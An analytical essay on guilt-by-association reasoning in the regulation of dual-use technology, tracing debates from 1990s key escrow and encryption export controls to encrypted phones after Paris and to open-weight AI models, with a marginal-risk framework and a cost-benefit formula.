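# Guilt by association arguments in the regulation of dual-use technology, from encryption to open-weight AI

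## What guilt by association means in technology policy, and how to test it

Guilt by association is the error of judging a thing by the bad people connected with it, without showing that it causes or adds to the harm they do. In technology policy, the thing is usually a tool that almost anyone can get. An official points out that terrorists, drug dealers or child abusers use it, and asks for a law that would restrict it for everybody. Sometimes the official is right to ask, but both sound and unfounded warnings can start by pointing out that criminals use the tool.

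Most of the tools in these disputes are dual-use, meaning they have both ordinary lawful uses and seriously harmful ones. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, not the company carrying it. Governments have proposed to get around it with key escrow, which keeps a copy of each decryption key for the authorities; later versions were called key recovery. The Tor network hides who is visiting which website by routing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. A mixer is software or a service that pools cryptocurrency from many people so that payments are hard to trace. Anyone with a 3D printer can make gun parts at home from downloaded files. The newest case is the open-weight AI model, whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run.

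Each side in such a dispute tends to have a central case, the user it cites as the reason for or against a rule. Supporters of a restriction often cite the terrorist, while opponents cite the dissident or the journalist protecting a source. Both cases can draw attention away from the lawful users whom a restriction would burden, most of whom are ordinary people.

### The fallacy and its sound relative

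The fallacy has this form: terrorists use X, terrorists are bad, therefore X is bad or the government should ban it. Both premises may well be true. *Guilt by Association Fallacy*, from the college writing guide Excelsior OWL, points out that the reasoning can be bad even when the association is accurate. The reasoning fails because the same argument would show that roads, maps, bread and telephones are bad, since terrorists use those too.

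The sound argument starts from the same fact but adds three premises: terrorists do more harm with X than they would without it, the proposed restriction would keep X from them at least in part, and the harm it prevents outweighs what everyone else loses. It then concludes that the government should restrict X. Evidence could undermine either of the first two premises, and people can openly debate whether the harm prevented outweighs the losses.

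In practice, guilt by association is hard to tell apart from an argument backed by evidence, because political statements are short. A police chief who tells a hearing that terrorists use a certain app may have evidence of many plots that depended on it, or may have no further evidence. It seems fairest to fill in the missing steps of the argument and then check whether they hold.

### Horsemen, Superusers and technopanics

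Complaints about this way of arguing go back to the early public internet. Tim May (1994), in *The Cyphernomicon*, gave it a lasting name during the American fight over key escrow. May belonged to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers and activists who wanted to spread strong cryptography. He listed alarmed press coverage of the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse" (money launderers, drug dealers, terrorists and pedophiles) among the pressures to limit the internet. When the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005) used the phrase in *Computer Crime Hype*, his list had kidnappers instead of money launderers, and a reader commented that Europe's four included neo-Nazis. These easy substitutions are a reason for some suspicion, because if any frightening group will serve, the speaker may not have asked what this particular tool does for that group.

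*The Four Horsemen* (1995), a message to the same mailing list, breaks the tactic into four stages. Someone wants to stop a "thing" without a good reason, picks a fear that many people share, tells the media that the feared people use the thing, and declares that the only remedy is to close it down or regulate it heavily. The description of the third stage mentions that the same criminals also have payphones, paper mail and private hotel rooms. This point is valuable because it raises the question of substitutes, meaning other tools that would serve a harmful user about as well if a law restricted the original one. The opening stage is weak because it assumes that the person asking for the rule has no good reason, which a critic has to show.

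Paul Ohm's *The Myth of the Superuser, Part One* (2007) makes a more scholarly version of the complaint. Ohm, a law professor, argued that "Superusers", the brilliant hackers who dominate debates about computer crime whatever the subject, are often so rare that lawmakers can safely ignore them. He considered some claims too wild to believe, such as the remark by the former White House cybersecurity chief Richard Clarke that "digital Pearl Harbors are happening every day". He also argued that ordinary people committed many of the crimes that the public blamed on experts. Police were finding that data thieves stole laptops, and prosecutors were finding that many identity thieves were methamphetamine addicts. Ohm also cited a University of Washington study of reported losses of personal records, in which 60 percent of incidents involved mismanagement by organisations and 31 percent involved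 hackers.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. As Ohm acknowledged, even a few Superusers deserve attention if they cause a large part of the harm, so a head count is not enough. The Washington percentages count incidents, but one hacker can take more records in an afternoon than a hundred careless offices lose in a year. Ohm also conceded that experts can build easy tools that give unskilled people the same power.

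Ohm's account of the damage is stronger. His full article, *The Myth of the Superuser* (2008), argues that once lawmakers believe in the Superuser, they pass broad, vague laws to catch him, which are then used against ordinary people. His main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which Congress widened repeatedly until, on his reading, breaking a contract or sending a great many emails could count as a felony. Another example is the search warrant. Because some criminals hide files cleverly, judges let the police search every file on a suspect's computer, even when the suspect has probably never hidden anything. Ohm's list of six harms also includes wasted police effort, wasted money, flawed scholarship and what he calls guilt by association. His example of the last is Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist whom the music industry threatened with legal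 action over his research into breaking copy protection.

*The Myth of the Superuser, Part Three, The Failure of Expertise* (2007) asks why computer security experts rarely estimate probabilities, when experts on nuclear power and climate do so routinely. It blames secrecy, the ease with which anyone can pass for an expert, and the tendency of computer scientists and criminologists to leave the question to each other. It also blames self-interest, since frightening stories help police forces gain powers and security firms gain sales. Its remedy includes a rule of thumb that legislators should heavily discount or ignore complaints about a danger when the person complaining keeps the details secret.

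The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2012), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, widened the subject from hackers to new media in general. He uses "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially one that young people adopt, and he grouped dime novels, comic books, rock music and video games with the internet. Threat inflation drives technopanics. Thierer took that term from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

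Thierer borrowed a scheme for arguments from fear, in which a speaker describes something frightening, claims that it will happen to you if you do A, and concludes that you should not do A. He used the campaign against violent video games to show where such arguments tend to fail. The evidence that A leads to the harm may be thin, other causes may explain the harm, people differ in how they respond, and milder remedies than a ban may exist. All four checks are useful, but Thierer goes too far in treating arguments of this form as fallacies in general. "If you drink that, it will poison you" has the same form and is excellent advice when the bottle contains bleach. The argument depends on whether A would in fact lead to the harm. His list of past panics that came to little has a similar limit. It shows that people often panic about media, but it is weak evidence that the next warning is wrong,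 particularly if that warning is about something very different.

### Six questions about marginal risk

Calling a threat inflated presupposes the disinterested analysis that Cramer and Thrall mention. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), written amid the debate over whether AI companies should publish model weights, tries to set out what such an analysis must contain. It adapts threat modelling, a computer security method in which engineers work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. Its central idea is marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what would happen anyway with existing tools. Little in its six-step framework is specific to AI.

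| Step | What it requires for open-weight models | The same question for any technology |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Name the misuse, such as scam emails written for one victim, and say who would carry it out and with what resources | Who would do what harm with this tool, and how? |
| Existing risk | Describe how much of this misuse occurs without open models | How much of the harm happens already? |
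| Existing defences | Describe the protections in place, from spam filters to criminal law | What already limits the harm? |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Show what open models add, given the risks and defences that exist | What can harmful users do with this tool that they could not do with the next best one? |
| Ease of defence | Consider how defenders can adapt, including by using open models themselves | Could society block the added harm without restricting the tool? |
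| Uncertainty and assumptions | State the guesses about future capabilities, costs and attackers | Which guesses does the answer rest on? |

The fourth step matters most, and its answer depends on the comparison chosen. An open-weight model that explains how a virus spreads may add nothing beyond an encyclopedia. Compared with a closed model, which runs on its developer's computers behind safety filters, it may add something, though how much depends on how well those filters work. Researchers often measure an AI model's uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Most older technologies have no comparable measure, so investigators have to reconstruct from past cases what the criminal would otherwise have done.

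Kapoor and Bommasani's group applied the framework to two misuses and reached opposite conclusions. In February 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for security holes. Attackers had long had programs that do this, defenders could run the same programs on their own systems, and the group knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They stated the assumptions behind this judgement, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not help attackers far more than defenders. Models have since become far better at finding security holes, so the low rating cannot be assumed to still hold.

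The group reached a different conclusion about sexual images made of real women without their consent, rating the marginal risk from open image models considerable. People had already made such images with Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But users could tune open models to depict a particular person, people without skill could then run the result, and victims had already come forward in several countries. The group also thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying models, some of which run on a phone. It favoured action against the specially tuned versions and against distribution of the images. So a warning can be right about a harm and still give little support to the broadest available restriction.

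Kapoor and colleagues checked seven existing studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not by itself establish added risk. They also acknowledged that the framework provides no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risks, and that it covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

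### A formula for the benefit of a restriction

The weighing needs a common measure. For a harm that recurs every year, a simple multiplication captures most of what is in dispute:

Benefit of a restriction = H × u × (1 − s) × e

H is the yearly harm done by the feared group, and u is the share of that harm in which the group uses the tool. Of that share, s is the fraction that would happen anyway with a substitute, so 1 − s is the fraction that depends on the tool. The variable e is the share of the group's access that the rule cuts off. If a government wants to read messages rather than ban the app, e is instead the share of the group's messages that the rule would open to investigators.

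Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group does $100 million of damage a year and uses the tool in 40 percent of it. Nine tenths of that 40 percent would happen anyway by other means, and the rule would cut off half of the group's access. The rule would then prevent $100 million × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = $2 million of damage a year. If the tool has five million lawful users and the rule costs each of them one dollar a year in weaker security, lost time or higher fees, the total cost is $5 million a year. It is a bad rule, even though the group is dangerous and does use the tool. A speaker would most likely cite the $40 million of damage "involving" the tool, which is twenty times what the rule would prevent.

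If nothing changes except that the group would manage just a fifth of that damage by other means, s falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the benefit rises to 100 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 16 million dollars, more than three times the cost. The group is no worse than before and uses the tool just as often. Because the benefit depends heavily on s, an honest estimate will often be a range. If s is known only to lie between 0.5 and 0.95, the benefit is between 1 million and 10 million dollars, and the rule may or may not be worth having.

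The value of e depends heavily on timing. Publishing a gun file or model weights is irreversible, because a developer can ask the main hosting sites to stop distributing a file but cannot recall the copies people already have. A rule that takes effect after publication may therefore have an e close to zero for that file, while the same rule a month earlier might have had a high one. Determined criminals also tend to get around a rule more readily than ordinary people do, so the share of lawful users who lose access can be much larger than e.

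Dollars are a crude measure of some of these losses. A dissident may lose her freedom if the police can read her messages, and any dollar figure for that would be largely made up. The formula is still useful in such cases because it quantifies the benefit, and people can then argue about whether that much safety justifies the loss.

### Why rarity does not refute a warning

The value of H in the formula comes from experience, but some dangers have no precedent. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000 each year without a certain tool and 2 in 10,000 with it. The tool adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance, or 100 expected deaths a year, even though no such attack has ever happened and most likely none will happen in the lifetime of anyone now alive. The starting figure already covers what attackers could do without the tool, so the estimate needs no separate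 allowance for substitutes. A rule that cut off half of the attackers' access would save about 50 expected lives a year.

A clean record is very weak evidence against such a warning. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of getting through fifty years without one is about 99.5 percent. If the tool doubles the yearly chance to 2 in 10,000, that figure is still about 99 percent. The two are so close that we cannot tell from fifty quiet years whether the tool has doubled the danger. Ohm's observation in 2007 that nobody had reported a death from an attack on a computer network is good evidence against the claim that such deaths were common, but it would be very weak evidence against a claim about one rare disaster.

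The same arithmetic is easy to abuse. If the tool adds 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths fall from 100 a year to one every ten years, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between those two probabilities. Thierer notes that people often confuse probability with outcome, because an event upsets them so much that they stop asking how likely its supposed cause was. He says the dispute should be about the probability. Whoever gives the warning should therefore explain, step by step, where the number comes from, in a form that others can check. They should report whether anyone has tried the dangerous task with and without the tool, which obstacle the tool removes, and whether others remain. Ohm's advice about secret evidence applies here too, though it is harder to follow when publishing the details would help an attacker.

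Thierer prefers resilience, meaning letting a technology spread, learning from what goes wrong, and relying on education and coping strategies before regulation. That seems reasonable for most of the harms he discusses, such as damage to a reputation or a child's exposure to violent games, because society survives the mistakes and can learn from them. Resilience is a much weaker answer to an event that kills a million people the first time it occurs.

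### Base rates

The base rate is the share of a tool's users who are harmful, and people regularly confuse it with u or with the share of harmful people who use the tool. Suppose a country has 125 terrorists, and 100 of them use a messaging app with 10 million users. A minister can truthfully say that 80 percent of terrorists use the app, but the base rate is 100 in 10 million, or one user in 100,000. Suppose the police then scan the app with software that flags 99 percent of terrorists and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 terrorists and about 100,000 innocent people, so a flagged user is about a thousand times more likely to be innocent than to be a terrorist, even though the software sounds very accurate.

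A low base rate matters mostly for judging the rule's harms, because any burden placed on every user falls almost entirely on lawful ones. The rule's benefit could still be large, since those 100 people might be planning something dreadful that they could not do without the app. When defenders of a technology point out that 99.999 percent of its users are innocent, they make a true and important point about who bears the burden, but they don't address what the remaining users can do with it.

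### The mirror errors

Opponents of restrictions sometimes make the opposite mistake and defend a tool by its most admirable users: dissidents use X, dissidents are good, so X is good and the government should leave it alone. *Association Fallacy*, on the website Logical Fallacies, calls this honor by association. It fails for the same reason as guilt by association, and the same test applies, which is to ask how users would fare without the tool. If a thousand dissidents use a tool and 900 of them would be just as safe with another, the tool makes only 100 of them safer. That may still be an excellent reason to protect it, particularly if the 100 would otherwise go to prison.

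The other error is to dismiss a real risk because someone has used it as a scare. Logicians call this the argument from fallacy. A conclusion may be true even if an argument for it is bad. The phrase "Four Horsemen" invites this mistake, since anyone can use it to dismiss a warning without looking into it. May himself acknowledged the dangers. *Cyphernomicon 8.3*, his chapter on anonymity, lists murder and bribery among its drawbacks and calls such crimes a major concern before turning to the horsemen. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, he predicted that governments would cite drug dealers, tax evaders and national security, and that "many of these concerns will be valid". He also expected criminals to be active users and foresaw markets for assassination, but he argued that none of this would stop the technology from spreading. In the terms of the formula, May granted that the harm was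 real and that criminals would use the tools, but his case depended on a very low e.

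## Key escrow and export controls on encryption, 1993 to 2001

The fight over key escrow began in 1992, when AT&T announced plans to sell a small, cheap device that would scramble phone calls. American officials feared that such devices would soon make court-ordered wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the Clinton administration responded with the Clipper chip, which scrambled calls but left the police a way to listen. Over the next seven years the government tried several versions of this idea and used export law to push companies towards them.

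### How the Clipper chip worked

Each Clipper chip had its own serial number and permanent key. According to *Encryption Technology* (Nunno, 1998), a briefing for Congress, the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology each held one of the key's two parts. Neither agency could unlock a call alone. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for that call. The chip then sent its serial number and a copy of the temporary key that was locked with the permanent key. An investigator with a court order could record the call, read the serial number, collect both parts of the permanent key, unlock the temporary key and hear the conversation.

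In 1994 the government made the Clipper design a federal standard for sensitive but unclassified calls and hoped that private companies would adopt it voluntarily. The law professor Michael Froomkin (1995) pointed out that adoption might not stay voluntary for long, because if the government used only Clipper, anyone who wanted to discuss sensitive matters with it would need Clipper too.

Companies objected strongly, above all to government agencies holding the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the design that let a patient user get a receiving chip to accept a fake block of data, which gave both parties strong encryption that the police could not open. That July the administration agreed to work on a system in which private "trusted third parties" would hold the keys. By 1996 officials were calling it key recovery, a name that emphasized the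 benefit to a company that had lost its own key.

A spare key helps people who lose access to their stored files, but nobody needs one for a phone call that has ended. In *Encryption*, a statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, FBI Director Louis Freeh (1997) agreed that sensible companies would want key recovery for their files. He said that only the police needed to decrypt messages in transit, so the market would not provide for it and Congress should step in.

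### Encryption as a munition

American law did not limit the encryption people could use inside the country, but it restricted exports. Strong encryption was on the Munitions List, the State Department's catalogue of military goods, so a company needed an arms export licence to sell it abroad. For many years the department generally did not license keys longer than 40 bits, except for banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

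A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with 250 linked computers. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2^16) times as much work. Thousands of linked computers broke one in five months that year, and in July 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 broke one in under three days. PGP, a free program that anyone could download, used 128-bit keys, which have too many possible values for all the world's computers to try, even working together.

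The export limit also weakened products sold in the United States, because most companies did not want to build two versions. In December 1996 the administration moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export products with keys of any length if they included key recovery. Without it, they could export 56-bit products for up to two years, provided they showed every six months that they were developing key recovery. Nunno reports that the department had approved about 50 applications on these terms by April 1998.

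Key escrow was officially voluntary, but the FBI wanted it to be mandatory. Freeh (1996), in *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety*, told the Senate Commerce Committee that key escrow was the only solution. When a senator asked what would happen if companies did not adopt it, Freeh replied that "we would look at mandatory controls". In September 1997 he asked for a law requiring key recovery in every encryption product made in or imported into the United States. The House Intelligence Committee wrote a similar rule into a bill that month, but the House Commerce Committee voted one down by 35 to 16. The administration said that Freeh spoke only for the FBI. He had probably wanted compulsory escrow for some time. *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, by EPIC, a privacy group that fought the controls, says that internal documents the group obtained show the FBI believed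 Clipper-type encryption had to be compulsory.

### Ramzi Yousef's laptop

Officials most often cited drug cartels, child pornographers and terrorists, according to Nunno. These are three of May's four horsemen. The main example of a terrorist was Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. In July 1996 Yousef was on trial in New York for a later plot to blow up a dozen American airliners over the Pacific. The Associated Press (1996), in *Computer Codes May Aid Crime*, reported that Freeh told the Commerce Committee the FBI still could not decode files on Yousef's laptop. A year later Freeh cited the laptop as an example of how encryption was already harming important investigations.

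Police found the laptop because of a fire. The fullest account is *United States v. Yousef* (2003), the Second Circuit's judgment on his appeal. On 6 January 1995 Yousef and an accomplice, Abdul Hakim Murad, were burning chemicals in a Manila apartment when smoke alarmed the neighbours. Police found bomb components, timers, bomb-making instructions and the laptop, on which Yousef had recorded flight times and the plan of attack. The bombings were two weeks away, and the judges thought the plot might have succeeded without the fire. Yousef fled the country within hours and the FBI arrested him in Pakistan a month later, so Freeh's 1997 statement is wrong that police seized the laptop while arresting him in Manila.

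The accounts of the files seem to conflict, but they would be consistent if investigators opened some early and others late. During the trial, *Encrypted files in terror case* (New York Times, 1996) reported testimony that some files were in code and that the police had failed to decipher part of them. Freeh's remark came a week later, about eighteen months after the fire. The jury convicted Yousef on every count that September. In later accounts, the files had been decrypted. In *Foreign Terrorists in America* (1998), Watson, the FBI's chief of international terrorism, told senators that investigators uncovered the details of the plot by decrypting the laptop. In the same testimony, he named the Yousef case as one that encryption was hindering.

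The case shows that a terrorist planning mass murder chose to encrypt his files, which was worth knowing in 1996, but it is poor evidence that encryption protected him. The fire exposed the plot, investigators got into the files, and the jury convicted him while some of them may still have been locked. The best argument for the example is that decryption could have taken too long. Yousef was free for a month after the fire, and another plotter, Wali Khan Amin Shah, escaped from custody a week after his arrest. If the only copy of the plan had been in a file that took a year to open, they might have tried again before anyone read it. The trial judge, Kevin Duffy, prodded the defence to point out that encrypting files was common, because he did not want jurors to think it "something that only bad guys do".

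### Denning and Baugh look for cases

In September 1996, Senator Charles Grassley said that Congress did not know how often encryption obstructed investigations, and he sponsored a measure to collect data on whether its criminal misuse was "actually a problem". *Crypto use to foil law enforcement?* (Broiles, 1997), a message to the Cypherpunks list, reproduces his speech. Grassley had carried out an informal survey of state investigators, which he called unscientific. In Colorado, encryption had halted an embezzlement inquiry. In Seattle, a prosecutor had encountered files encrypted with PGP, which the police had not tried to open. In New Jersey, investigators in an assault case had gone to three federal agencies before one could read the suspect's files, which contained child pornography and nothing about the assault.

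In *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Dorothy Denning and William Baugh (1997) described how they collected cases. Denning was a computer scientist at Georgetown University and the best-known academic supporter of controls on encryption, and Baugh was a former assistant director of the FBI. In late February 1997 they emailed a questionnaire to two lists, one for high-tech crime investigators and one for intelligence specialists, and to many individuals in policing and computer forensics, some of whom passed it on. They also asked the FBI and investigators at an FBI conference, and talked informally to people they knew, including some abroad. They left out classified national security cases.

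They gathered more than 20 incidents. To estimate a total, they asked the FBI's computer forensics team, which said 5 to 6 percent of its 2,000 cases in 1996 involved encryption, or somewhat over 100. They then applied 5 percent to rough case figures for other forces and estimated 250 to 500 cases in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide. They thought the number of cases was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year.

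Encryption had derailed only a few of the investigations that Denning and Baugh heard about, including two into thefts of intellectual property and one into counterfeiting. Another, into the suicide of an 11-year-old boy who had been molested, stalled because police could not open his electronic organiser. In most of the others, the authorities got the key from the suspect, found it on a disk, guessed the password, exploited a weakness in the software or won a conviction on other evidence. One company that recovered data for the police reported success with 80 to 85 percent of mass-market programs. An updated version of the study, *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999), gives details of individual cases.

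| Case | How investigators fared with the files | What difference it made |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway | Found the key on a floppy disk | The files held evidence said to be crucial, including plans to use weapons of mass destruction |
| Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow | Broke the commercial software he used; the key was his Russian code name | Investigators said that failure would have weakened the case |
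| Edward Leary, who bombed the New York subway | Broke the encryption after a substantial effort | The files were of little use, and other evidence convicted him |
| Kevin Poulsen, a hacker | Reportedly used a government supercomputer for several months | Nearly 10,000 pages of evidence, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| A Maryland drug suspect thought to be forging documents | Never got in | A conviction on the drug charges only |
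| A professor suspected of trafficking in child pornography | Never got in | Campus police dropped the investigation |

The Aum case should worry both sides of the key escrow debate. The cult had already killed 12 people, and it kept its plans in files that nobody could have read without the key, which the police found because its members were careless.

The sample is not representative. Investigators were probably more likely to report a case with memorable encryption than a routine one, which would exaggerate the problem. But a survey of known investigations would miss any plot that encryption hid completely, which would understate it. Denning and Baugh also stressed that their reassuring cases involved seized computers. Police can ask a suspect for his password after a search, but not while secretly tapping his phone.

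Even so, the results made Denning less sure about controls. Garfinkel (1997) reported in *Encryption expert revises views* that people had expected the study to call for tighter restrictions. Instead it recommended only that the government collect better data, on the outcomes of cases as well as their number. Denning told him that she had stepped back from advocating controls and was "in a greater state of questioning about what we should do". She did not come out against controls, though, and five weeks later she and Baugh told the Senate that the country was "at the leading edge of what could become a serious threat".

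### The forecast

The government's best argument was that criminals would get strong encryption without trying if Microsoft and the telephone makers built it into everything, as Denning and Baugh predicted. In the mid-1990s, a criminal who wanted strong encryption usually had to find, install and learn a separate program, and most did not bother. Most of the investigators who spoke to Denning and Baugh had not yet seen large organised crime groups use it much. William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the government, told the 1996 hearing that encryption would not spread widely until companies marketed it and helped people use it, so there was still time to act.

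Freeh argued that even criminals would end up using products with escrow if these became the standard and could not exchange messages with other products, since criminals also need to deal with banks and other ordinary organisations. He never said that escrow would stop every criminal. His argument is respectable. In the formula, e, here the share of a group's messages that the police could read, would depend on what came installed on the computer, and would be far higher if the rule took effect before people got used to other products.

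Losing wiretaps could also do great harm. Freeh cited a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two New York tunnels. Court-ordered surveillance helped the FBI break it up while the plotters were mixing explosives. According to *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, a chapter of a 1996 National Research Council report, the FBI told the Council that wiretaps had also stopped a Chicago gang from shooting down an airliner with a stolen military weapon. But the same chapter reports that judges approved only about 1,000 criminal wiretap orders a year, most of them for drugs and gambling, and in 1988 none concerned arson, explosives or weapons. These figures exclude national security wiretaps, which came under a separate law.

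The early numbers gave the forecast limited support. Encryption frustrated 5 of the FBI's court-approved intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. *Crypto must be controlled* (Webster, 2000) quotes a press report that Freeh counted 53 cases in 1999 in which the FBI could not read the files, though this count may not be comparable with the earlier ones. But when the FBI's forensics team began counting properly in 1998, only 12 of its first 299 reports (4 percent) mentioned encryption, slightly below the estimate for 1996. Denning and Baugh noted, however, that more criminals were using computers, so the number of cases could be rising even if the share stayed the same.

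The forecast about ordinary criminals was more convincing than the forecast about terrorists. Escrow by default would have caught people who used whatever came with the machine. Yousef had encrypted his files by January 1995, when doing so still took some effort, and since he was prepared to build and test bombs on two continents, he could have gone on using PGP. The main example used to argue for the rule was therefore among the people it was least likely to reach. Lawful users would have had to trust whoever held the spare keys. Roel Pieper, president of Tandem Computers, told the 1996 hearing that thieves could steal such keys, disgruntled staff could leak them, and others could obtain them through bribery. Freeh himself often testified that foreign governments were spying on American companies, and a store of keys would have been an obvious target for them.

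The National Research Council's position was closer to the critics'. It opposed any legal limit on the encryption that people could make, sell or use within the United States. It called key escrow unproven and advised the government to experiment with it but not promote it aggressively. It wanted export controls relaxed step by step but not abolished. The committee, 13 of whose 16 members had received classified briefings, also concluded that the country could debate the matter adequately without classified information. That at least partly answers the objection that the decisive evidence was secret. The Council did share the FBI's worry about encrypted files, which it thought were arguably a much greater threat to police work than encrypted calls, because investigators seize records far more often than they tap telephones.

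Phones that encrypt their contents by default gave the forecast its first real test, more than a decade later.

### Why the controls ended

Foreign companies were already selling encryption that American companies could not export. Nunno cites a September 1997 survey that counted 653 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, 275 of which used the 56-bit American standard. Officials replied that few people used the strong products. The controls were also easy to get around, because they covered software but not books. The makers of PGP printed its source code, and volunteers in Norway scanned the pages and put the program on a server there, after which licensing could not undo its release.

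Industry argued forcefully that the controls were costly. Netscape's president estimated that his company lost $40 million in exports in 1996 alone. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated that the policy would cost the whole economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. That range is wide and depends heavily on indirect effects, so it mostly indicates that the policy would do economic harm, rather than how much. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition against the controls. The following month the Commerce Secretary, William Daley, said the policy was right but its implementation had failed.

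The government also faced a challenge in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed an arms licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court panel upheld her ruling two to one in May 1999. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which set aside the panel's opinion, and the government changed its rules before the judges could decide. Bernstein's victory therefore left no binding precedent from the appeals court, but it made the old system look legally fragile.

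The administration retreated in stages. In July 1998 it announced that financial institutions in 45 countries could buy strong American encryption without key recovery, and it loosened the rules further in September. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single review, except to a few states that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Officials still thought criminals would use encryption, but they seem to have concluded that the controls hindered criminals too little to justify the burden on everyone else, since they covered only American exports while foreign products and free downloads multiplied.

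### After 11 September 2001

The old argument returned within days of the attacks on New York and Washington. On 19 September, *The Terrorists Are Winning the Cyber War* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) said that terrorists hid their communications with encryption software. The next day, the New York Times (2001) referred to Freeh's testimony about Yousef's laptop. Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire called for requiring encryption products to include a means of access for the authorities, but dropped the idea about a month later.

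*Terror groups hide behind Web encryption* (Kelley, 2001), a USA Today article from February 2001, had already cited American officials and experts who said that Osama bin Laden and his associates were hiding encrypted maps and photographs of targets inside pornographic pictures online. The article deserves little weight, since USA Today concluded in 2004 that its author, Jack Kelley, had fabricated substantial parts of several other major stories.

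Investigators found that the September 11 hijackers had sent unencrypted e-mails, as USA Today itself reported in October (*Hijackers' e-mails were unencrypted*, 2001). Telepolis' *How the terror trail went unseen*, also from October, called the attacks the first test of who had been right about terrorism and encryption. The attacks were a fair test of the claim that a major plot would depend on encryption, and the claim failed. But one plot could not show that other members of al-Qaeda never used encryption or never would.

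Congress left encryption out of the Patriot Act, the main American counterterrorism law passed after the September 11 attacks. Freeh, who had left the FBI a few months before the attacks, still thought this was a serious mistake. Freeh (2004), in *Testimony of Louis J. Freeh*, told the national commission on the attacks that Yousef's files showed terrorists "exploiting this technology to defeat our most sophisticated methods". The commission's report described a simpler method. Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, and Ramzi Binalshibh, who coordinated the plot from abroad, had pretended to be students discussing courses, using "architecture" for the World Trade Center and "law" for the Capitol. An eavesdropper would not have needed a key to hear those words, but would still have had to work out what they meant.

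## Encrypted phones and messages after Paris and San Bernardino

In the 1990s, Freeh predicted that criminals would get strong encryption without trying. That came true in the autumn of 2014, when Apple released phone software that locked a phone's contents so that even Apple could not open them. Messaging apps made similar changes, and in April 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users. James Comey, then director of the FBI, used the term "going dark" for the problem that arose when investigators had a court's permission to read a message or search a phone but could not do so.

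Congress showed little interest in a new law. In August 2015 Robert Litt, the senior lawyer for the American intelligence agencies, suggested in an email that a terrorist attack in which encryption had hindered the police might change that. Schneier (2015), in *Paris Attacks Blamed on Strong Cryptography and Edward Snowden*, quoted his advice about "keeping our options open for such a situation". Critics read the email as a plan to exploit a tragedy. A milder reading is that Litt thought only a real example would persuade people. That is reasonable, but he was still waiting for a case to support a policy that many officials already wanted.

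### Paris, November 2015

On 13 November 2015 an Islamic State cell killed 130 people in Paris. Less than two days later the New York Times reported that European officials believed the attackers had used encryption, though it was unclear what kind. Forno (2015) set that passage beside a television interview in which Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, said "we don't know for sure yet", then predicted that the attackers would turn out to have used encrypted apps.

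According to Reason's *Encryption Cleared*, the CIA's director, John Brennan, hoped the Paris attacks would be a "wake-up call" for Europe and blamed Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked details of American surveillance in 2013. Senator John McCain planned a law requiring back doors, which are built-in ways for the authorities to read encrypted data. Representative Michael McCaul said the attackers had used the messaging app Telegram, but Techdirt's *French Police Report On Paris Attacks Shows No Evidence Of Encryption* points out that nobody else was saying so at the time.

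The New York Times soon removed its story without explanation and redirected the link to another article. Its later article *Encrypted Messaging Apps Face New Scrutiny Over Possible Role in Paris Attacks* (2015) reported that American and French officials had no definitive evidence for their presumption that the attackers had used encryption. Some outlets also reported that the attackers had plotted over the PlayStation 4 games network, which did not offer end-to-end encryption. Reason's *Paris Terrorism No Excuse for Anti-Encryption Efforts* traces that story to a Belgian minister's general remark about PlayStation three days before the attacks.

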